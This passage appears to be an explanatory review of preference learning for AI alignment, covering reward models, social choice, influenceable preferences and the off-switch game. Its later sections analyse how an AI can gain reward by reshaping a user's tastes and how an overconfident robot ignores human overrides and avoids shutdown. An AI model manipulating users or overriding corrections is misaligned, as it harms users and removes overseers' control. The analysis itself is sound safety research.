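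Annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three colleagues who rank *a* first falsely claimed to prefer *c* to *b*, the average for *b* would fall to 50 per cent and *a* would get the highest score.

Pooled choices also don't show how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 20, the average gain is 3.2, but 80 per cent of the choices go against showing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the ranking of options by average utility from an unlimited number of such choices. Bradley-Terry does recover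 that ranking if the hidden differences between people are independent across options and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for each. The grant example breaks this condition because people's views of the grant information vary far more than their views of most other content.

Noise in individual choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and *a* beats *b* 55 per cent of the time. Everyone could value *a* at 0.2 more than *b*. The same result could also occur if three quarters of people value *a* at 1 more and the rest value *b* at 5 more, in which case people on average value *b* at 0.5 more. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which the standard method gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

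### Detecting hidden differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden context by training a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. They then calculate *r²*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. They attribute the rest, the variation within each answer's scores, to hidden context.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tried two versions of the model, one that represents the range by a mean and variance and one that uses a fixed list of possible scores:

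| Training data | *r²*, mean and variance | *r²*, list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, without saying which | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the hidden change of criterion. But they give quite different values of *r²* for the same data, so a single value means little without another dataset to compare it with. Ordinary noise also counts as hidden context in this framework, so a low *r²* doesn't show that people have lasting disagreements.

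The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. When the researchers used the list-of-scores version and ranked answers by the low end of their range, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

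### How likely are Condorcet cycles?

If three people each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a majority cycle, or about 6 per cent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gets a similar figure for a large population by simulating random shares of people holding each ranking. The paper also shows that if there are no ties, any longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three, so developers who know the majority choice for every pair can tell whether a cycle exists by checking only sets of three options.

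The paper proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, assuming at least three annotators whose rankings are independent. The theorem holds if all rankings are equally likely, or if better responses tend to rank higher and their weights stay within fixed limits.

This theorem holds the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. If the responses are fixed and have different weights, adding annotators makes a cycle less likely, because the majority in each pair becomes more likely to prefer the response with the higher weight, and the weights form a ranking. The theorem is therefore mainly about panels that are small compared with the number of responses. For example, three annotators ranking a thousand answers will almost certainly produce a cycle.

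A cycle does less harm if some other response beats every member of it. In the paper's example of four responses, the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them by 51 to 53 per cent. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as the number of responses grows.

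Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to reward models, estimates the probability that one response beats another and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If there are no ties, it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it would propose *a* to the five colleagues. For the three colleagues in the cycle, it would propose each itinerary a third of the time. This treats them evenly, but the method relies on the same pooled percentages, so it still cannot account for how strongly each person feels.

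### Can a pooled record show what types of people are in it?

Pairwise choices are often not enough to divide annotators into types and recover a ranking for each. Suppose half of a population ranks three itineraries *a, b, c* and the other half ranks them *c, b, a*. Choices between any two itineraries then split evenly. The same happens if half the population ranks them *a, c, b* and the other half *b, c, a*. Even unlimited pairwise choices cannot distinguish these two populations, although *b* is nobody's favourite in the first and *c* is nobody's favourite in the second. Asking people to pick their favourite of all three would distinguish them.

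Raheja and Pochhi state a general version of this result, that identifying the distribution of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses. They give no proof and credit the result to "Qin et al.", but the paper in their reference is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026). According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), that paper argues that comparisons of two responses can confound the preferences of different groups in ways that only additional structure or richer feedback can resolve.

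Rankings of three are not always enough either. Suppose half of one population ranks four itineraries *a, b, c, d* and the other half ranks them *b, a, d, c*, while a second population is split evenly between *a, b, d, c* and *b, a, c, d*. For any three of the itineraries, each ranking would be equally common in both populations. Only rankings of all four would show whether the people who prefer *a* to *b* also prefer *c* to *d*. To use less data, researchers have to restrict the possibilities, for example by assuming that there are only two types of people and that each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model.

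Knowing which choices came from the same person can help as much as offering larger menus. In the example with three itineraries, one annotator's answers to all three pairs would reveal their ranking. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking the same person about a single pair more than once is useful too. When choices between two options are anonymous, an even split cannot show whether there are two opposed camps, everyone chooses at random, or nobody has a preference and the form forces them to pick.

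Suppose annotators are split into two equal camps and choose their own camp's answer 95 per cent of the time. Two annotators picked at random will disagree half the time, but an annotator who judges the same pair twice will give different answers only 9.5 per cent of the time. If everyone tosses a coin, both figures will be 50 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two figures is half the lasting disagreement, measured as the variance in people's average answers when one option counts as +1 and the other as −1. Repeated judgments do not show how many people had no preference, so annotators also need to be able to decline or mark a tie.

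The researchers tested the method only on artificial data. The method assumes that an annotator's preference stays the same between the two answers and that the second answer is independent of the first. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices will look like lasting disagreement.

### Serving everyone with one policy

Even with a full list of types, developers who train one policy for everyone must decide how to combine their preferences. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward across people. Each person's rewards include a constant that nobody can observe, and a rule such as "maximise the reward of the least satisfied person" can produce different results depending on those constants. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards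 avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

Even with equal weights, an average of people's fitted rewards gives more influence to those who choose more consistently, because the scale of each person's fitted rewards depends on that consistency.

Anonymous choices cannot identify the average reward, as the 55 per cent example shows. Shirali and colleagues find that direct preference optimisation follows the Borda count instead, so its result depends on which alternatives developers sample, even with infinite data. Developers can partly correct this by collecting two comparisons from each person, which gives some evidence of how much people differ.

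If every type of person judges every pair, a suitable training objective does lead to the best policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The paper proves that no objective that trains the policy directly can use the remaining pairs and still guarantee the best policy. Developers can use those pairs by training a separate reward model for each type, though this takes more resources. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang also question, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, whether the usual methods satisfy users even on average.

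People also contribute unequally to pooled overrides, so the record may not be representative even if the group of users is. If one colleague replaces every proposal they dislike and the others rarely bother, that colleague's preferences will dominate the overrides.

### When a system's choices mix the user's preferences with its own

A record can also mix the preferences of a person and a machine. Suppose the assistant now books trains without asking. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether its bookings can reveal whose preferences it follows. In his Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the system chooses an option is

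*α* × (the human's probability) + (1 − *α*) × (the probability under the system's own preferences).

The human and the system each have a positive weight for every option and choose each option with probability proportional to its weight, as in Luce's rule. Compliance, *α*, is how often the system follows the human. Alignment, which is separate from compliance, is how similar the two sets of weights are.

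Here is his worked example, with itineraries as the options. The researcher observes these probabilities:

| Menu | Option | Traveller | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*a, b, c*} | *a* | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| | *b* | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| | *c* | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| {*a, b*} | *a* | 3/5 | 7/15 |
| | *b* | 2/5 | 8/15 |

The traveller's odds of choosing *a* over *b* are three to two on both menus, as Luce's rule requires. The assistant's odds are even on the larger menu but seven to eight on the smaller one. This violates independence, which shows that the assistant is mixing two sets of weights.

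To find *α*, write *s₃* and *s₂* for the assistant's probabilities on the larger and smaller menus, and *h₃* and *h₂* for the traveller's. Then calculate

*D* = *s₃*(*a*)*s₂*(*b*) − *s₃*(*b*)*s₂*(*a*) = 1/45

and

*M* = *s₃*(*a*)*h₂*(*b*) + *h₃*(*a*)*s₂*(*b*) − *s₃*(*b*)*h₂*(*a*) − *h₃*(*b*)*s₂*(*a*) = 2/45.

*D* measures how far the assistant violates independence, and *M* is the same measure taken across the assistant and the traveller. Each set of weights satisfies independence by itself, so only the terms that mix the two sets remain. These terms are multiplied by *α*(1 − *α*) in *D* and by 1 − *α* in *M*, so *D*/*M* equals *α*, which is one half here.

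If we subtract the traveller's half from the assistant's probabilities on the larger menu and rescale, we get 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The assistant's own weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 and the traveller's are 3 : 2 : 1, so half the time the assistant follows the reverse of the traveller's ranking.

If the assistant always chooses with the same probabilities as the traveller, this method cannot show why. The assistant may be perfectly aligned, with the same weights as the traveller, or perfectly compliant, with different or even opposite weights that it never acts on. The difference would matter if the assistant occasionally acted on its own weights, because an aligned assistant would still book the same trains, while one with opposite weights would sometimes book the worst train for the traveller.

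Suleymanov also considers a researcher who observes only the system's choices. With at least four options, the researcher can identify the two sets of weights from these choices, except in special cases where the numbers happen to coincide. But the researcher can't tell which set belongs to the human, because a system that follows the human's weights 70 per cent of the time and its own 30 per cent behaves exactly like one with the two sets swapped and the percentages reversed. The researcher can still measure how far apart the two sets are.

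These results are theoretical and assume exact probabilities. If independence held in the example, the assistant would take *a* from {*a, b*} half the time, but it actually does so 46.7 per cent of the time. The two rankings are complete opposites, yet it would still take about 900 choices from {*a, b*} for this difference to reach two standard errors, even if we knew the probabilities for the larger menu exactly.

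The model can also mistake variation in a person's preferences for a machine's own preferences. Suppose the traveller has one set of weights for business trips and another for holidays, and the assistant copies both. If the log doesn't give the purpose of each trip, the assistant's bookings will look like a mixture of the traveller's preferences and its own. Observing the traveller's own choices would reveal the mistake, because they would violate independence too.

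### Several orderings in one chooser

In 2002, the economists Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed explaining inconsistent choices with the fewest rankings that together account for all of them. Two are enough for Record C. The ranking *a, b, c* explains the choices of *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, and *c, a, b* explains the choice of *c* over *a*.

Orderings that can switch freely will fit any record, as will a utility that can change with every choice. The explanation can be tested only if something other than the choice determines which ordering applies, such as the date or whether the traveller has a suitcase.

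Choices are more likely to fit by chance when the researcher allows more than one ranking. Suppose a traveller chooses between every pair of four itineraries in May and again in September. If the traveller tosses a coin each time, the choices have a 0.6 per cent chance of fitting one ranking throughout, but a 14 per cent chance if the researcher allows a different ranking in each month.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has a longer half-life. In nearly every case, the choices did not fit a single score for each item with independent noise, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain.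 This was true even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

They then fitted mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ordering, and estimated the effective number of orderings. For the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B; it was 2.6 for pooled human answers. A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering.

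Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ordering may represent a distinct system of values absorbed from training data. That is doubtful as a general explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.1 orderings for half-lives, a factual task with one correct ordering where values are irrelevant. Several partly wrong rules of thumb could produce the same pattern. The initial test also doesn't rule out a single stable ordering in which some pairs are harder to compare than others, which was Si's explanation for similar patterns in people. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but became less reliable with five, so the highest estimates need particular caution.

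### When the interaction changes the preference

A traveller who has never thought about night trains may have no preference about them until the assistant suggests taking one. If they accept, get used to night trains and keep choosing them, their later choices may pass every consistency test. But a different first suggestion might have led to a different and equally consistent ranking. The record would then show a real preference that the interaction helped to create.

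*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change, partly in response to what the system does. The same event can therefore have different values before and after a change. The paper shows that existing training methods may reward systems for influencing people in questionable ways.

Suppose the traveller makes one trip a month and scores a direct train at 4 and a night train at 1. After one night train, they score night trains at 6. If the assistant counts each trip by the traveller's score at the time, a year of night trains is worth 1 + 11 × 6 = 67, compared with 48 for a year of direct trains. By the original scores, the night trains are worth 12. An assistant that maximises the total of current scores therefore has a reason to change the traveller's taste. One that uses the original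 scores would keep booking direct trains even after the traveller had come to prefer night trains.

Choices alone don't even establish the total of 67, because the scores before and after the change have separate free constants, like the scores of two different people. Subtracting 3 from every score after the change wouldn't alter any predicted choice, but it would reduce the total to 34, below the total for the direct trains. To compare the two years, the developers have to judge whether the traveller is better off with the new taste. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and finds that each either fails to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

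### What data separate drift from inconsistency?

Suppose the traveller takes *a* over *b* 95 per cent of the time until the end of June, and only 5 per cent of the time afterwards. Over the whole year, the choices split evenly, as they would for a traveller who tossed a coin. Repeating the question after a few minutes and again after a few months would distinguish the two travellers:

| Interval between the two questions | Reversals if taste changed in July | Reversals if choices are random |
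|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 9.5% | 50% |
| May to September | 90.5% | 50% |

This is like the comparison between two camps of annotators, except that it compares the same person at two different times. The researcher can ask other questions between the repeats to keep the traveller from answering from memory.

Further repeats can show what kind of change occurred. If the traveller prefers *b* whenever they have no suitcase, their choices should switch back when they have a suitcase again. A lasting change in taste would not reverse. If several people share an account, the reversals should coincide with changes in who is using it. The researcher needs to choose the possible explanations in advance, because in a long enough log some variable will match the reversals by chance.

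Timing alone can't show whether the assistant caused a change. The traveller might have come to like night trains anyway, because of a new job or a friend's recommendation. To measure the assistant's influence, developers could randomly vary the early proposals across many travellers and later offer everyone the same menus. If travellers who were offered more night trains at first choose them more often from the later menus, the proposals had an effect. This experiment deliberately influences people's tastes, which is harder to justify for political news than for trains.

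The later menus should not mark any option as the assistant's proposal, so that the developers do not mistake greater trust in the assistant for a change in taste.

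## What can be done when several rewards fit the data?

Two scores, one based on hours and the other on changes, fit every recorded choice by the traveller with the heavy suitcase. The developers can look for evidence that fits only one of them, or book trains that neither score rates very badly. They can also have the assistant check with the traveller before it books.

### Asking questions on which the candidates disagree

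More choices among the original four itineraries cannot distinguish between the two scores, but the developers can ask about a journey that is not in the timetable. Suppose they offer a choice between a direct train that takes six and a half hours and the usual itinerary *b*, which takes five hours with one change. Under Bradley-Terry, the score for hours predicts that the traveller takes *b* 82 per cent of the time, and the score for changes predicts 27 per cent. If the two scores were equally likely beforehand and the traveller takes the direct train, the score for changes becomes four times as likely as the score for hours.

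A slower direct train would separate the scores better. If it takes ten hours, the score for hours predicts *b* 99.3 per cent of the time, while the score for changes still predicts *b* 27 per cent of the time. Taking the direct train would then favour the score for changes by 109 to 1. Statisticians measure the expected value of such a question in bits, where one bit would decide between two equally likely candidates. The question about the six-and-a-half-hour train has an expected value of 0.23 bits, and the one about the ten-hour train 0.50.

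An answer can be hard to predict and still be useless. If the traveller has to choose between two identical direct trains, both scores give each train a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, so the answer can't show which score is right. A system that asked whenever it could not predict the answer would waste questions on pairs like this. There is also no point in distinguishing two rewards that lead to the same action in every situation the system will meet.

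Extreme questions have drawbacks too. Few travellers have considered a ten-hour direct train, so their answers may not predict their real bookings well. The question can also only separate the candidates on the developers' list. If the traveller cares about both hours and changes, the answer will favour whichever of the two wrong scores is closer to their preferences on that question.

### What the log should keep

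Developers can also get more out of the overrides they already collect. Suppose the assistant proposes *c* when *a* and *b* are the only alternatives, and the traveller replaces it with *a*. If we ignore the effort of overriding and rule out ties, the number of rankings that remain depends on what the log keeps:

| Kept in the log | What follows | Rankings left, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the traveller replaced *c* | Something ranks above *c* | 18 |
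| The menu | *a* or *b* ranks above *c* | 16 |
| The substitute | *a* ranks above *c* | 12 |
| The menu and the substitute | *a* ranks above *b* and *c* | 8 |

Keeping both takes a few extra fields, and the developers may not be able to reconstruct them later because trains sell out and timetables change. A full record also lets the developers reinterpret old overrides. For example, if they learn that most travellers look only at the top two suggestions, they can shorten the recorded menus to match.

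### Past choices or written instructions?

Developers could ask people to describe their preferences instead of inferring them from choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested which works better. Its analysis covers 267 adults in the United States, who each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose lotteries for them, and could see their earlier choices as they wrote. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave the earlier choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another, and counted how many of the later choices each copy predicted. Participants could earn a bonus from a lottery that one of the copies had chosen for them, so they had a reason to do both tasks carefully.

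The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71 per cent (*p* < 0.001). A copy with neither was right 65 per cent of the time. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same choices, reached 75 per cent.

Two past choices between closely matched lotteries raised accuracy as much as the instructions did. Two choices from easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, raised it only to 68 per cent, significantly less than the instructions did. Nearly everyone chooses the same way in the easy pairs, so those choices hardly distinguish one person from another.

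The instructions seem to have done worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from a participant's 13 choices, a copy of Claude that followed those instructions was right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy achieved using the choices themselves.

Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. The participants who gained most from choices often departed from expected utility in ways made famous by the economist Maurice Allais. Such a person might prefer a small prize for certain to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Expected utility implies the same preference in both pairs, because the second only divides the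 probabilities in the first by four. The experiment could detect up to four reversals of this general kind per person. Each reversal was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices, and people with no reversals showed no significant gap between the two methods. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences need a longer description, since the person has to explain how they treat probabilities as well as prizes.

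Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to choose one of the two copies to make decisions for them, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half.

The experiment treats people's later choices as the correct answers. If someone misjudges the same kind of lottery both times, a prediction that repeats the mistake counts as right, and instructions that describe what the person would want on reflection count as wrong. The three-point advantage therefore shows that earlier choices predict later ones slightly better than instructions do, but not which better reflects what people want. A system given both choices and instructions also needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and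 GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time.

### Evidence about how strong a preference is

Most pairs have only one label, so Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, estimates the strength of a preference from side information, such as response times or the number of annotators who agreed. One annotator may be twice as fast as another, so the method uses only the order of these signals, and only within a group where they are comparable, such as one annotator's answers.

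Suppose an annotator takes one second to choose *a* over *b* and three seconds to choose *c* over *d*. ResponseRank treats the faster choice as the stronger preference. If *s₁* is the gap between the scores of *a* and *b*, and *s₂* the gap between those of *c* and *d*, training maximises

exp(*s₁*) / [exp(*s₁*) + exp(*s₂*) + 1] × exp(*s₂*) / [exp(*s₂*) + 1].

Each 1 in the formula stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which the method ranks last so that training pushes the real gaps above zero. The formula gives 0.49 when the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, but 0.22 when the gaps are swapped, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. Bradley-Terry gives 0.64 in both cases. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Suppes and Winet that, under reasonable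 assumptions, the order of the differences in utility determines a utility function except for its unit and additive constant.

On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry to do equally well. The results on real text were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers, and tested the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

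| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better |
| The annotator's own label, "clear" or "slight" | 0.6 points better, not significant (*p* = 0.414) |
| Response time | No benefit |

Response times failed on MultiPref, although in the experiment with tilted bars they gave far more information about the size of the difference than the choices did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's annotators took longer because they also had to give ratings and reasons, which would hide any link between response speed and strength of preference.

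Agreement is also a doubtful measure of how strongly people prefer an answer, because four people who all slightly prefer the politer answer agree just as completely as four who strongly prefer it. RewardBench 2 measures whether a model ranks answers correctly, so the three-point gain does not show that the gaps between the model's scores are right.

### Training people to answer as the model assumes

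Knox and colleagues found that regret, or how far the driving in a clip falls short of the best possible, predicts people's choices better than the sum of the rewards. Developers could change their model of people's choices to reflect this. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to bring people's answers closer to a chosen model. They taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then encouraged them to judge clips either by the sum of the rewards or by regret.

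| What the researchers did | People per group | Answers closer to sums? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (*p* < 0.05) | Not significantly |

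Developers can't display the numbers in practice, because if they knew them, they would not need to learn the reward. Rewording the question is the easiest change. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effects as small. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question designed to favour a third model moved people towards the regret model, but not significantly towards the third model.

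Answers that fit the model better do not always lead to a better reward function. Participants who had learned to add up the rewards did so more consistently than the control group, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to near-optimal driving less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of sums, which the van example illustrated. Answers that follow the model therefore remove one source of error, but not the ambiguity that the model creates.

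The method also raises the worry that training shapes what people say they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their reward functions, not the reward functions themselves. They could check this in their game because they had set the rewards, but nobody can make that check when an annotator judges medical advice or a poem. An annotator who has learned to look at immediate outcomes may leave out a concern the rule does not cover, such as whether the advice is condescending. The answers would probably also become more consistent, so a consistency test would not detect the omission.

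One way to limit the danger is to ask explicitly different questions and record which question each answer belongs to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing if judged by the sum of rewards, but buying the ticket was a bad decision if judged by regret. Learning both answers would tell us more than learning only one.

### Guarding against the worst reward that fits

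Sometimes developers cannot get more data, but the assistant must still make a decision, such as which train to book. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and act as if it were the true one. They propose keeping every reward that fits and calculating the loss each possible decision would cause if each of those rewards were true. The system then chooses the decision whose largest loss across those rewards is smallest.

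In the paper's example, a system estimates how much a person called Alice prefers one way of driving to another. Her reward depends on which objects she passes on the road, and six pieces of feedback narrow it to a set of possible rewards. Within that set, the difference in reward between the two ways of driving ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't show which one she prefers. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set might give −0.62 when the truth was 1.02, an error of 1.64. The true difference for Alice was 0.39.

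Developers can also use the largest possible loss to judge whether the data are good enough. If a loss of 0.82 would be unacceptable, they know before deploying the system that they need more feedback.

Caution has a price, which the suitcase example can illustrate. Engineering works have slowed the direct train to six and a half hours, and the two scores from the old record disagree about what to book:

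| Train | Loss if only hours matter | Loss if only changes matter | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 6.5 hours | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| One change, 5 hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cautious choice is the train with one change. But suppose other evidence puts the probability that the traveller cares about changes at 90%. The cautious choice then has an average loss of 0.9, compared with 0.15 for the direct train. The traveller loses an average of 0.75 more per trip to avoid a 10% chance of losing 1.5. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities for the candidate rewards. Developers who have reasonable probabilities may do better to minimise the average loss, and use the worst case only for decisions that could do serious harm.

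A worst case also depends on the units of the rewards. Measuring losses instead of rewards removes the free constant, but the unit is harder to remove. If the data fix only the order of the traveller's preferences, doubling the score for changes fits the data equally well. The train with one change would then have a loss of 2 in the third column, and the cautious choice would switch to the direct train. Lazzati and Metelli keep the losses finite by requiring each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1, but they assume that range rather than derive it from the feedback.

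### When to let the person decide

The assistant could also propose a train and wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this is worthwhile. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise value for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth. Switching off is worth zero.

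Suppose the robot's action is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If the robot waits for the decision of a person who never makes a mistake, the person will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision carries information about the action's value. A robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to a switch that lightning might trip at random, because the switch being tripped would carry no such information.

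People do make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to a person who gives the wrong answer at some known rate. If the rate is *e*, the person allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 2 × *e* = 1.2 − 2*e*.

This is more than 0.4 as long as *e* is below 40 per cent. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

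| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 − 2*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.8 − 2*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.98 − 2*e* | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. But if the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −2, a robot that was 99 per cent confident that acting was right should still wait for anyone who errs less than about a third of the time.

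Waiting also takes the person's time and attention. At 60 per cent confidence, and with a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 more than acting, so a question is worthwhile if the time and attention needed to answer it are worth less than that. At 99 per cent confidence, waiting is worth only 0.02 more, even if the person never errs.

These limits are sensible if the robot's probabilities are right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

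### Confidence in the wrong reward

The same calculation goes wrong if the robot is confident about a false reward. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that an action is good and thinks the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If the person tries to stop it, Bayes' rule lowers that probability only to 92 per cent, so the robot would still estimate that going ahead is better. If it had started at 60 per cent, the same override would have lowered the probability to 14 per cent.

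Repeated overrides would eventually change the first robot's estimate if it treated the person's mistakes as independent. A second override would bring the probability to 55 per cent and a third to 12 per cent. But if the robot's model allows for systematic mistakes, such as a traveller misreading the same timetable every week, it can attribute all three overrides to the same mistake.

A missing feature can produce this false confidence. Suppose every reward that the travel assistant considers depends only on hours. When the traveller replaces the five-hour train with a slower direct one to avoid carrying the suitcase between platforms, the override is a mistake under every candidate reward. More such overrides raise the assistant's estimate of how often the traveller errs, without lowering its confidence that only hours matter. If they occur on a fifth of trips, an assistant that is 90 per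 cent sure of its proposals would calculate that it should book without asking. The worst-case method does not help, because its guarantee covers only the rewards on the list.

The way developers collect preferences can have a similar effect. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who have to choose between options they cannot compare. They may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes every pair has a better option would treat this inconsistency as error. In the extreme case, where people choose by tossing a coin, the system would estimate an error rate of 50 per cent, above the 40 per cent limit in the first example. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system's model has to allow for incomplete preferences, in which some pairs have no ranking.

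They also prove that a robot will stay under an imperfect person's supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that person's utility. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot show that other rewards also fit the data. Partial identifiability can therefore be useful, because a system that keeps track of the remaining candidate rewards has a reason to wait.

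However, in a version of the game where the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, giving the person more information, or the robot less, can reduce the robot's incentive to wait. Nayebi attributes this result to Garber and colleagues (2025).

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

If uncertainty about the reward is too fragile a basis for deference, designers can make deference part of the objective. A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes five separate scores in a strict order of priority. From highest to lowest, they are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and performing the task.

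The score for deference is 1 if the system waits and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off. In the case with 99 per cent confidence and a 10 per cent error rate, acting scores 1.96 on the task and waiting scores 1.78. The two options differ by 2 on deference, so if the other scores are equal, any weight above 0.09 on deference makes waiting better. The value of the task has a limit, so Nayebi can choose a weight large enough to exceed any possible gain from acting. He proves that, in a single round of the game, every optimal policy then waits whenever it can, whatever the system believes about the reward or the person's reliability. If the system has learned the scores imperfectly, the probability of a failure still has an upper bound, which grows with the errors.

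Such a system would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a system can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off. His guarantee of benefit also assumes that shutting down is not harmful on average, and that the person stops the system whenever their information makes shutting down the better option. The clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without assessing them does not meet the second condition. Developers also need a source for the scores for truthfulness and irreversible effects, and if they learn them from human choices, the ambiguities of reward learning return.

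Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design in a different way. They show that if a system simply adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, it cannot both be useful and reliably shut down when told to. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. Whether shutting down is good or bad then depends on what the person has asked for.

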